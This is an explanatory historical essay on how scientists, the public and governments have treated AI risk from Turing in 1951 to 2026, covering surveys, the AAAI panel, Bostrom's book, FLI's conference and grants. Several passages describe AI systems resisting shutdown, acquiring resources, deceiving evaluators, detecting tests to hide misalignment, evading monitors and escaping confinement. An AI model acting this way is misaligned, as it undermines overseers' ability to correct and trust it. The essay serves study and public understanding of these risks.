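# Is AI risk taken seriously? Scientific, public and government attention from 1951 to 2026, and the missing technical solution

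## What AI risk is and how attention to it can be measured

AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence (AI) systems cause large-scale harm. Without a qualifier, the term refers to catastrophic harm. Its most severe form is existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent and severe loss of human power over the future. The idea is nearly as old as the computer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence published by the British government, traces it to Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener, three founding figures of computing. According to the report, experts today disagree widely about the risk. Some consider human extinction plausible, while others argue that AI systems will never acquire the abilities needed to cause such a catastrophe, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

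### The core worry

The central worry is that people will build a capable system that pursues a goal different from what they wanted, and then find that they cannot correct it. A system has a goal, in this sense, if its behaviour reliably steers towards some outcome, whether or not it has a mind.

In *Of myths and moonshine*, a comment for the website Edge.org, Stuart Russell (2014), a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, compared such a system to the genie in the lamp, the sorcerer's apprentice and King Midas: "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want."

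The fairy tales illustrate a problem with optimisation. Suppose that *n* quantities describe the result of an action, but the designers' objective includes only *k* of them, where *k* is smaller than *n*. Nothing in the objective keeps the other quantities at levels people can live with, so the optimiser will push one of them to an extreme if that improves the objective even slightly. Russell claimed only that this will often happen, and that the result may be highly undesirable if people care about one of the omitted quantities.

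The AI researcher Dorsa Sadigh told Quanta Magazine (2020) that anyone on the street, if asked what a self-driving car should do, would say it should avoid collisions. But if a trip's score depends only on the chance of a collision, and that chance falls as the car slows down, the car gets the highest score by not moving. If the designers add a penalty for arriving late, the car will move, but the score still leaves out the passengers' comfort, so the car may brake hard enough at every shadow to make them ill. In both cases the software has no bug and does what its designers specified.

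With a car this is a nuisance, since an engineer can switch it off and rewrite the score. The second half of the worry is that this remedy might fail. *Stuart Russell's description of AI risk*, from AI Impacts, reproduces the argument that any sufficiently capable system will prefer to keep itself in existence and to acquire physical and computational resources, because both help with whatever task it has. A system scores worse if somebody switches it off before it finishes its task, so some of the plans that score well put the switch out of reach.

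Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend. This takes more than writing a better objective, as two experiments that Bengio and colleagues describe show. In one, researchers used feedback on answers to improve AI systems, and the systems became better at convincing human evaluators that they were right without becoming right more often. The feedback was a poor measure of what people wanted. In the other, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. The objective was correct, but the agent had learned to go to the spot instead of the coin.

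Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Bengio and colleagues argue that it requires three things at once: the system is able to undermine human control, it tends to use that ability, and people have deployed it somewhere that gives it the access to do so. Experts disagree mostly about how likely each of these is. Someone who expects very capable systems may still think that developers will train the tendency out of them, or that no sensible operator would grant the access.

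People also disagree about how severe an event must be to count as loss of control. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the safety organisation Apollo Research, compared definitions from laws, reports and papers and found no common one. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI includes cases where control could be regained. A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in the US Senate covers, among other things, any system that acts contrary to its operators' instructions. Stix and colleagues propose grading events by how much harm they do and how hard they are to interrupt. They call minor and easily contained events "deviation", and keep "strict" loss of control for permanent ones such as human extinction. A chatbot that ignores an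 instruction may already count under the Senate bill's wording, while no event has ever met the strict definition. Stix and colleagues warn that this confusion could make people take the danger less seriously, since false alarms over small incidents would make the whole subject look speculative.

### Other harms, and people who doubt the core worry

Much of the harm that people fear or already suffer from AI is different, in that people may still be able to switch the system off but do not want to, or cannot agree to. In misuse, the system does what its user wants, and the user wants to do damage, for example by breaking into a computer network. A biased system treats some groups worse than others. Misinformation misleads people whether or not anybody meant it to. Job loss can follow from AI that works as advertised.

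Misuse and loss of control can overlap, since someone could deliberately instruct a system to escape human control. Misuse can also be catastrophic without any loss of control, for example if AI helps someone make a biological weapon. Catastrophic misuse therefore falls under AI risk, even though it need not involve the loss of control that worried Russell.

People can take bias, misinformation and misuse seriously and still reject the core worry. An opinion essay in Scientific American named wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography as the real threat of AI and described its potential to wipe out humanity as imagined. DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* took a similar position in response to a public letter calling for a pause in AI development. The statement, whose signatories had written a critique of large language models, attributed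 the harms to the acts of people and corporations that deploy automated systems, and asked for rules on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour. If that diagnosis is right, reducing the harms requires controlling the companies that deploy AI.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object on other grounds. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, and criticise the habit of treating it like a separate species. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan nevertheless call advanced AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. They want a broad set of defences that includes alignment, and consider society's resilience the most neglected of these. They and Russell would probably give similar answers to a survey question on whether AI could do great harm,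 but different answers to one on what to fund first. General concern about AI is therefore a poor measure of concern about loss of control. People who doubt the risk of losing control may still take other harms from AI seriously.

### Three levels of seriousness

People can show that they take a danger seriously by what they say, what they work on and pay for, and what they do differently because of it. Each of these has a different kind of evidence, which misleads in different ways.

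Stated opinion is the easiest evidence of attention to collect, from surveys, open letters and speeches. But people can state an opinion without giving up much, and their answers depend heavily on the question. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) found that 77% of the AI experts he surveyed agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate such risks, so at least a fifth agreed with both.

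Resources are papers, staff and money, and counting them requires deciding what belongs to AI safety research. In the plainest sense, this is research aimed mainly at reducing harm from AI systems rather than making them more capable. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) defends a similar definition, under which work on bias, privacy and misinformation fully counts. Harding and Kirk-Giannini observe that people in the field often act on a narrower idea, centred on catastrophic risks from future systems. They think this is a mistake because it ranks efforts by label rather than merit. Their proposal may well be the better way to run a field, but it is less suited to measuring attention to catastrophic risk, because a rising total could include no work on that risk.

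Two counts of "AI safety papers" can differ many times over without either being wrong, because they can define the field differently. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project that tracks research output, found no accepted definition of AI safety research, so it wrote its own, which is roughly research on making AI systems do their intended job in real conditions with minimal adverse side effects. Analysts labelled articles according to this definition, and a classifier trained on those labels then sorted the English-language AI articles in a large database. The definition covers robustness, explainability and bias as well as alignment. It usually leaves out research agendas and most work on privacy-preserving machine learning, and it tends to exclude policy research and papers whose main contribution is to reframe a problem. A study of discrimination in credit scoring would therefore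 count, but an influential essay on why advanced systems might resist correction might not. ETO tells readers to treat its numbers as estimates.

Changed behaviour means things people do differently because they have the danger in mind, such as making rules, delaying releases or pausing work. It is the hardest of the three to fake, though motives are often mixed, and a company may delay a product for reasons that have nothing to do with safety. Some of it is now law. Stix and colleagues point to California's Senate Bill 53, which includes loss of control among the critical incidents that developers of the most advanced AI must identify, respond to and report, and to the EU code of practice, which lists it as a systemic risk for them to assess and mitigate. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would have the US Department of Energy evaluate the likelihood of such scenarios, but until it passes it binds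 nobody and is closer to stated opinion. Practice may also lag behind the rules. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), an agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, says that developers could have prevented many recent AI incidents with methods that already existed.

The levels can differ widely. In an invented example, a field has 1,000 researchers at ten companies, with a combined budget of $1 billion a year. In a survey, 800 of the researchers say that their technology might cause a catastrophe and that the danger deserves serious attention. Twenty work on preventing it, with $10 million of the budget. No company has ever held back a product because of the danger. The field scores 80% on stated opinion, 2% on staff, 1% on money and zero on changed behaviour.

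People in this field can sincerely worry about a danger and still not work on it. One researcher may be afraid but have no idea what experiment to run. Another would gladly switch to the problem, but her employer hires only for products. Each of the ten companies may believe that if it delays, the other nine will not. More funding could let the second researcher switch, but it would not help the first. Her obstacle is tractability, which is how much progress extra work on a problem can be expected to bring. Action can also exceed concern, for example if a government forces all ten companies to test their products for a danger that most of their staff think is far-fetched.

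### What "solution" can mean

People often say that AI risk has no technical solution, and they may mean any of three things by it.

A solution to AI risk can be a method that works today, such as a training technique or a monitor that keeps current systems doing what their developers intend, to some tolerable standard. It can also be a guarantee for future systems, including ones far more capable than any that exist, or an agreed test of whether anyone has achieved either of these. A company may say that its methods work because they reduced bad behaviour in its latest model, while a critic says that nothing is solved because there is no assurance about the model five generations later. Both may be honest, but without an agreed test they cannot settle the matter or find out how much they disagree.

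A guarantee can be more or less ambitious. The philosopher Carlsmith's *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* defines a solution as building superintelligent AI agents and safely getting the main benefits of their abilities without losing control. This definition does not require that still more powerful systems be safe, or that the safety last.

It is hard to agree on a test of whether a safety method works, partly because some AI models can tell when they are being tested. Casper and Mindermann describe this as a major challenge to safety testing in practice, because such a model may understate harmful abilities or conceal misalignment. They add that developers increasingly use AI systems to oversee other AI systems, including in safety evaluations, so human operators may struggle to verify the oversight. Bengio and colleagues report that penalising behaviour that evades oversight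 sometimes produced models whose outputs evaded the monitor but still missed the intended goal. A good test result therefore doesn't show whether a method works or has only taught the model to pass. One proposal is to make developers present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use, but someone must still judge whether the evidence is good enough.

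The first question is how seriously researchers, governments and the public have taken AI risk from 1951 to December 2026, as shown by what they say, what they fund and work on, and what they change. The second is whether the lack of an agreed solution, or of an agreed test for one, affects how seriously they take it. It might discourage people, as it does the frightened researcher with no experiment to run. It could also alarm them into acting, since a danger that nobody knows how to remove seems to be a reason for more caution.

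## 1951–2013: Early warnings and how AI researchers answered them

Alan Turing told listeners of the BBC radio programme *The '51 Society* in 1951 that machines might one day take over. In his talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951), he thought that once machines could think, they would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to each other, so people should expect them to take control at some stage, as in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*. His argument concerned machines' abilities and did not explain why machines that outdid people would also do things people did not want.

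### Wiener's warning and Samuel's reply

Nine years later, Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave a reason. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science*, Wiener (1960) argued against the common belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. His counterexample was a checkers program that recorded past games and adjusted the weight it gave to features of a position, such as the number of pieces gained, until the weights fitted the games that ended in wins. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat the man who had programmed it.

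Wiener thought such machines dangerous because they are fast and literal-minded. If a machine acts faster than people can understand what it is doing, they step in too late. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner is bankrupted by unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. A machine trained on war games might likewise win on points at the cost of the country, if the rules for victory differed from what the country wanted. When nobody can interfere in time, Wiener wrote, people must be sure they have given the machine "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it". His article also uses the genie and the sorcerer's apprentice, which Russell used in 2014.

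Arthur Samuel of IBM, whom the checkers program had beaten, replied in Science that September. "A machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic," he wrote, as quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. He argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are its programmer's, or subsidiary ones that the machine derives from them by rules the programmer wrote.

Samuel's argument is a good answer to anyone who fears that machines will develop a will of their own, but a weaker answer to Wiener, whose bottle factory has no will and follows its instructions exactly. Samuel could fairly have replied that the owner of a real factory in 1960 would notice the bottles piling up and shut it down. But that reply depends on the limited speed and power of machines at the time, and Wiener was writing about where they were heading.

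Samuel held to his view for two decades. *Artificial Intelligence* (Samuel, 1962), an abstract for a social science journal, called AI "neither a myth nor a threat to man". He told Fortune magazine that people would stay in control because a machine can do nothing until somebody shows it how to proceed. He allowed that someone might build a machine as complex as the brain that acted independently, but *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964) reports that he put the chance at about that of every American having a heart attack on the same night. After Wiener's death, *The Future of Automatic Machinery* (Samuel, 1981) described Wiener's later worries as almost paranoid and "largely unjustified". That was a reasonable description of the previous twenty years, since computers had done a great deal of good and no catastrophe had occurred, but those years provided little evidence about machines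 much more capable than those of 1981.

### Good's intelligence explosion

The statistician I. J. Good described how machines could get so far ahead. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined such a machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can. That machine could design a better one still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

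Good wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow once a machine could design better machines, but this needs a further assumption about how hard each improvement is. Suppose that each machine designs a successor twice as able, that the first design takes a year, and that design time falls in proportion to ability. The second design then takes six months, the third takes three, and ability passes any given level within two years. Suppose instead that improvements get harder to find, so that the first successor is 50% better than the original machine, the next is 25% better than the first, the one after that 12.5% better, and so on. Ability then never exceeds about 2.4 times that of the original machine, even though Good's premises still hold.

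Good opened his paper by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, and he thought somebody would probably build one before 2000. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012), a timeline of early arguments on the forum LessWrong, quotes a 1970 paper in which Good hoped for a thorough discussion of safeguards by 1980 and proposed an association to hold it. In the 1970 paper he also explained why being ready to cut the power might not be enough. The machine could recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid, choose older men with no fear of losing their jobs, and later replace them with robots. He advised keeping an eye on the machines' "motivation", as one would with politicians.

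### Warnings from outside the mainstream

In *Technological Singularity*, a talk at a symposium co-sponsored by NASA, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) argued that the obvious safeguards against greater-than-human intelligence would fail. He said he would be surprised if such intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Some people hoped to lock such a system up and use only its answers. Vinge asked his audience to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. The prisoner could do a year's thinking in about 32 seconds of the masters' time, and over several such years would surely find a way out. Another proposed safeguard was to build rules into the system. Vinge replied that rules strict enough to work would make it less capable than a system without them, so competition would favour the dangerous version.

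Vinge considered human extinction possible, but he thought progress would continue even if every government in the world were in deadly fear of it. Readers who accepted this had reason to be afraid but could do very little about it. He suggested more research on joining human and computer intelligence, but admitted he could not be sure this was any safer.

In *The Basic AI Drives*, a paper for the first conference on artificial general intelligence, AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2008) argued that ordinary goals could make an AI dangerous. His example was a robot built only to play chess. Without special precautions, he argued, it would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. Any system that scores worse when switched off has a reason to resist it, even without a wish to live. Copies would protect the robot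 against the loss of the original, and more computing power would help it find better moves.

These are the "subsidiary intentions" that Samuel had allowed for in 1960. Samuel found it reassuring that they come from the programmer, but Omohundro argued that they can be harmful even when the programmer's own intention is harmless. His argument does assume that the robot can foresee the switch and do something about it. An ordinary chess program of 2008 considered only moves on the board, so the argument did not yet describe any existing machine.

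Omohundro had expected people to ask how to design such systems safely. Instead, some people in his audiences stood up "red in the face" and screamed at him, he recalled in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016).

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had co-founded the Singularity Institute to work on the problem, published the chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* the same year. He distinguished between builders choosing the wrong goal for a system and builders choosing a good goal but ending up with a system that does not pursue it. The coin-collecting agent described earlier failed in the second way.

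Much of this discussion took place outside universities. Vinge's and Good's ideas circulated on the extropians mailing list from the 1990s, and between 2006 and 2012 the Singularity Institute ran the Singularity Summits, conferences for futurists, entrepreneurs and some academics. *The Problem with 'Friendly' Artificial Intelligence*, a critical essay in The New Atlantis, argued that writings by proponents of "friendly" AI were still far removed from programming and building a machine that behaved morally.

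### Why little research followed

AI researchers had good reason to think the danger was remote. Burck reported that in 1964 no chess program played much better than an advanced novice. Herbert Simon, one of the field's pioneers, had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and he still stood by that in 1964, but it took forty years. Progress was slow and funding was cut in the 1970s and 1980s, a period known as the "AI winter". *Large Language Model Safety* (2024), a survey of the field, reports that researchers learned from this that autonomous AI was harder and further off than they had believed.

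*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports the results of a survey from a 2006 conference marking the fiftieth anniversary of AI as a field. The organisers asked when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 people who answered, 41% said it would take more than 50 years and another 41% said never. Someone who gives either answer has little reason to study how to control such machines.

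Distance cannot be the whole explanation, though, because some researchers were worried much earlier. In 1972 the British AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists in or near the field. He asked whether intelligent machines might eventually take over human affairs. In his summary, which Müller and Bostrom quote, about half of those who answered called the risk negligible, most of the others called it substantial, and a few chose "overwhelming". Michie did not report how many people answered this question, so these fractions may be based on few replies. Still, hardly any research on the subject appeared, though even a few dozen worried specialists might have produced some.

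The early warnings gave researchers nothing specific to work on. Wiener wanted people's understanding of machines to keep pace with the machines' performance, and Good wanted an association and attention to machines' motivation. Neither named an experiment to run or a theorem to prove, and scientists tend to leave a problem alone when they have no method for studying it. Weak machines made this worse, because a program from 1970 had no motivation to examine and no way to resist its operator. The two causes are therefore hard to separate, and the record does not show which mattered more.

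### The AAAI panel of 2008–2009

The profession's first organised response came in 2008. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research was then president of the field's main scientific society, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). He commissioned a Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI lists 25 members, counting the two chairs. Tom Mitchell, Barbara Grosz, Andrew Ng and Sebastian Thrun were among them. The panel's task included reviewing and answering concerns that people might lose control of computer-based intelligences.

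The panel divided into three focus groups:

- David McAllester led the group on the pace of progress, public concerns, control and guidelines.
- Milind Tambe led the group on potentially disruptive advances and their timing, whose subject became "shorter-term challenges" in the chairs' report.
- David Waltz led the group on ethical and legal challenges.

After several months of email and telephone calls, members met at Asilomar, on the Californian coast, on 21–22 February 2009. The chairs chose the place partly because molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA. They noted, however, that the biologists had met during a moratorium on fast-moving research, whereas AI researchers openly called their own field's progress somewhat disappointing.

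In August 2009, Horvitz and Selman published an interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*. They described overall scepticism about an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity" and large-scale loss of control. The group on pace and control suggested telling the public how unlikely these outcomes were and turning attention to shorter-term challenges that people could act on.

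Yet the same group agreed that it would be valuable to research methods for understanding and verifying the range of behaviours of complex computer systems, so as to minimise unexpected outcomes. Some members also wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" and technical work on the forms one might take, to learn how likely each was. The verification proposal is close to what Wiener had asked for, and it gave researchers a more definite task.

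The panel was more willing to act without evidence on nearer problems. It knew of no case in which criminals or hostile governments had used AI's learning and reasoning abilities in malicious software, but it still called for work on the threat through security, cryptography and intrusion detection. It may have been willing to do so because those fields already had methods and specialists. The panel also recommended work on privacy, machines that can explain their reasoning, smooth handovers between automated systems and people, and legal liability for what autonomous systems do.

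The report contains no vote and no probabilities, so "overall" scepticism could cover a wide range of views. It was meant to be provisional, but no final version had replaced it when a book on the singularity reprinted it three years later as *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs* (Horvitz and Selman, 2012). The panel's more lasting product was the plan for a standing study of AI's effects on society, which *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014) traces back to the panel.

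### Müller and Bostrom's survey

Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, two philosophers at Oxford, asked for the numbers that the panel had not given. In 2012 and 2013 they sent a short questionnaire to four groups: participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, participants in two conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI), members of the Greek AI association, and the 100 most-cited living authors in AI. Of the 549 people they contacted, 170 (31%) replied.

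They asked about "high-level machine intelligence", defined as a machine that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Later expert surveys used a more demanding definition. Assuming no major disruption to science, the median respondent gave a 10% chance of such a machine by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. These figures exclude respondents who answered "never", as 16.5% did for the 90% date. The median respondent also gave a 75% chance that, within 30 years of such a machine existing, machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions.

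Again assuming that such a machine would exist, respondents then assigned probabilities totalling 100% to five possible long-run effects on humanity. On average, they gave 13% to "on balance bad" and 18% to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

| Group | Replies | Median year for a 50% chance | Bad or extremely bad | Extremely bad alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2048 | 35% | 18% |
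| AGI conferences | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2040 | 36% | 24% |
| Greek AI association | 26 of 250 (10%) | 2050 | 19% | 6% |
| Most-cited authors | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2050 | 21% | 8% |
| All | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2040 | 31% | 18% |

The overall 31% is an average of the probabilities respondents gave, not the share of experts who expected a bad outcome. About two-thirds of the replies came from two groups of participants at conferences that Müller or Bostrom had organised or hosted, and these participants knew who was asking. Among the 55 respondents from the other two groups, the average was about 20%.

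People who considered the subject misguided may also have stayed away. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI, refused to take part and called the questionnaire biased and a waste of time. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not replied and got three more answers. Two came from the group of most-cited authors, and both expected such a machine earlier than that group had. The third came from a participant in the philosophy conference, who expected it later than that group's median but earlier than its mean. Three answers are too few to show whether non-response skewed the results, and they allow no comparison on the question of harm.

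The most-cited authors, the group closest to the AAAI panel's part of the field, gave existential catastrophe an average probability of 8%. A panellist who held that view could have honestly signed the 2009 report, since an outcome with an 8% chance is unlikely. The same panellist could also have thought that the risk deserved far more research than it was getting.

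## 2014–2017: A bestselling book, popular talks and two conferences

In May 2014 the British newspaper The Independent published *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, an article by Stuart Russell and the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. A Hollywood film about superhuman machine intelligence was in cinemas, and the four warned that dismissing the idea as science fiction might be the worst mistake in history. They wrote that the effects of AI depend in the short term on who controls it, and in the long term on whether anyone can control it at all. They argued that people would surely do more than promise to leave the lights on if an alien civilisation announced that it would arrive in a few decades, but that the world was doing roughly that little to prepare for AI.

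As evidence, they said that little serious research on the problem was being done outside four non-profit institutes. Hawking, Russell and Tegmark sat on the advisory board of one, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) (Cambridge Faculty of Philosophy, 2014), and Tegmark was president of another, the Future of Life Institute (FLI). The article was therefore partly an appeal for the authors' own cause, though that does not make their description of the field wrong.

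Only Russell worked on AI, and critics soon complained that the most prominent warnings came from outsiders. *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?*, a 2015 post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, noted that its author knew of no substantial work on AI by Hawking, Bill Gates or Elon Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX.

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out later in 2014. He used the word for an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. His central argument has four steps:

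1. Machines could pass from roughly human ability to far beyond it, perhaps quickly, through the intelligence explosion that Good had described.
2. High ability does not bring good goals with it, so a superintelligence could pursue an aim that no person would find worthwhile.
3. Nearly any aim gives a system reasons to gather resources and prevent interference, as Omohundro had argued.
4. The first superintelligence might therefore shape the future to suit its goal, and people might have no second chance to correct it.

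Bostrom concluded that people should work out how to control such a system before anyone can build one. Most of the steps in his argument were old, but he put them together at book length and showed how each of the obvious remedies, such as confining the system, might fail. He did not claim that a breakthrough was near.

The book became a New York Times bestseller, and Musk and Gates endorsed it, according to BioEdge, a bioethics news site. The policy researcher Miles Brundage reviewed it in the journal Futures under the title *Taking superintelligence seriously* (2015). The New Yorker's profile of Bostrom, *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), reported that many prominent AI researchers found his basic views implausible, or a distraction from nearer benefits and moral problems, partly because AI systems of the time could barely guide a robot to open a door.

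### The Puerto Rico conference

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), founded in 2014, wanted to bring those researchers into the discussion. From 2 to 5 January 2015 it held a conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, which it funded together with CSER and Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype. According to FLI's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the aim was to bring people who build AI together with experts in economics, law and ethics, and to identify promising research directions.

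AI researchers had reason to come because the organising committee included the three founders of the AI company DeepMind (Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman), Google's director of research Peter Norvig, and Horvitz and Selman, who had chaired the AAAI panel of 2008–2009. Musk also attended, as did people who had warned of the danger for years, including Bostrom, Vinge and Yudkowsky. The caption of the group photograph names about 80 people.

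FLI admitted no journalists and barred attendees from sharing each other's talks or statements without permission. It did not announce the meeting until it was over, according to a LessWrong post, *Slides online from "The Future of AI"*. The organisers said they kept the press out so that people could speak candidly. A researcher whose colleagues thought the subject silly could discuss it there without newspapers reporting the conversation. Many of the speakers' slides are now public, but no public record shows what people said in the discussions, or whether anybody changed their mind.

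Loss of control was one of several subjects on the programme. Separate three-hour sessions covered the economy, how and when people might create human-level AI, and law and ethics. The session on loss of control was titled "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" Bostrom, Selman, Tallinn and Musk spoke, and Legg, Vinge and Yudkowsky were among the panellists. In the afternoons the participants split into smaller groups on the beach.

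Futurism's *What is AI?* reports that most of the AI researchers present guessed that human-level AI would arrive before 2060. In the 2006 conference survey, 82% of respondents had chosen "more than 50 years" or "never". But FLI had chosen its guests, and the two questions differed, so the difference in answers is weak evidence that AI researchers in general had changed their minds.

### The open letter and its research agenda

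On 11 January 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published an open letter signed by more than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers, according to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015). The letter, reproduced in FLI's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), called for more research on making AI "robust and beneficial". It said that AI systems "must do what we want them to do" and that researchers could start on concrete problems straight away. It referred to "potential pitfalls" but did not mention extinction, superintelligence or loss of control.

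This mild wording let people with very different opinions sign. Yudkowsky and Bostrom signed, as did Yann LeCun, who headed Facebook's AI laboratory, and Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, who publicly rejected the fear of superintelligence. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, also signed. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), the version in AAAI's magazine, gave the total as nearly 7,000, and FLI's page later showed 11,251. The signatures are good evidence that leading researchers considered safety research legitimate, but they are little evidence of how likely the signatories thought a catastrophe was, since a person who put the chance at zero could have signed.

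The agenda attached to the letter was more specific. Russell, Daniel Dewey and Tegmark wrote it, and *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) describes its list of research topics as examples, not a complete programme. For software, they organised the topics around four questions:

- **Verification:** have the engineers built the system to its specification?
- **Validity:** does a system that meets the specification still behave badly?
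- **Security:** can an attacker manipulate it?
- **Control:** can people correct it once it is running?

Researchers could work on all four questions with the systems of 2015, so a specialist in checking aircraft software could contribute without first deciding whether she believed in an intelligence explosion. Wiener and Good had not offered researchers such a way to contribute. The paper also discussed how each question would change if systems grew much more capable, and it considered machines that might resist correction.

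### Musk's 10 million dollars

Four days after the letter, Musk gave FLI $10 million for a research programme. According to CSER (2015), most of it was for technical work and the rest was for fields such as economics, law and policy. Musk said the letter had prompted him to give the money, because leading AI researchers were saying that safety was important and he agreed. He already advised CSER, and had attended the conference and signed the letter himself, so he might well have given the money even if thousands of others had not signed.

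Nearly 300 applicants responded to FLI's call for proposals. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) reports that in July FLI announced awards of about $7 million to 37 teams. About $6 million came from Musk. The other $1,186,000 came from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that wanted to support good proposals that Musk's money could not cover. Its adviser Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, helped review the applications.

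The largest known award, $1.5 million, went to a joint Oxford–Cambridge policy centre, and a study of how to keep weapons under human control received $136,000, as Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI* reported. Excluding the centre, the average was about $158,000 per project, for up to three years. That might pay for a doctoral student or part of a researcher's time, but probably not for a laboratory.

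Three of the projects aimed to have AI systems learn people's preferences from their behaviour. Benja Fallenstein of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly the Singularity Institute, received funding to study how to keep superintelligent systems aligned with human values. Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon University worked on systems that explain their decisions, and Michael Webb of Stanford studied the economic effects of AI. Only some of this research concerned loss of control, so the programme spent less than the full $7 million on catastrophic risk.

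Open Philanthropy called this the first grant competition aimed at mainstream academic work on AI safety, but it also noted that FLI's staff were all volunteers, the timetable was tight, and some applicants could not tell which research was eligible. Finalists heard that proposals under $100,000 had a better chance, and several applicants considered withdrawing because the money hardly justified the paperwork. Open Philanthropy suspected that this was partly why the projects included rather little on deep learning, the method behind most of the recent progress in AI. It thought the biggest danger was that the research might turn out to be useless for safety, since nobody could yet tell which directions would matter once systems became far more capable.

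### Three TED talks

Bostrom, Russell and the writer and neuroscientist Sam Harris had all attended the Puerto Rico conference. They then took the argument to a much larger audience through talks for TED, an organisation that posts short lectures online. Each told the audience that nobody had solved the problem he was describing.

Bostrom summarized his book in *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?* (2015). He said that a weak AI given the goal of making people smile would tell jokes, while a superintelligent one might take over the world and put electrodes in people's faces to keep them grinning. He admitted that the example was cartoonish and, like Russell before him, compared the problem to King Midas's wish. Like Vinge, he doubted that locking such a system up would work for long, and he did not trust an off switch either.

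Bostrom was nevertheless "fairly optimistic" that people could solve the problem. He thought they could build an AI that uses its intelligence to learn what they value and wants to act on it, so nobody would have to write down all human values in a programming language, a task he called beyond hopeless. He expected this to be difficult, though less difficult than building superintelligence, and feared that somebody would build superintelligence before anyone had solved this problem. He wanted as much of the solution as possible ready in advance, but conceded that some of it might have to wait until people knew how the system worked.

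Harris was far gloomier. In *Can we build AI without losing control over it?* (2016), he said that people, himself included, fail to feel the danger even when they accept the argument for it. He said his audience would not have enjoyed a talk that persuaded them their grandchildren would starve, but that people find death by science fiction fun.

Harris assumed that intelligence is information processing in physical systems, that people will keep improving their machines, and that human intelligence is nowhere near the maximum. He concluded that any rate of progress would eventually produce superintelligence. His argument has the same gap as Good's. If improvements keep shrinking, machines could get better for ever and still stay below human intelligence.

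He told the audience that he had no solution beyond recommending that more people think about the problem. He also wanted something like a Manhattan Project (the American programme that built the atomic bomb) to work out how to avoid an arms race and build AI in line with human interests. He said there was no way to stop AI progress. An alarmed listener therefore had little to do unless she could join such a project or press a government to start one.

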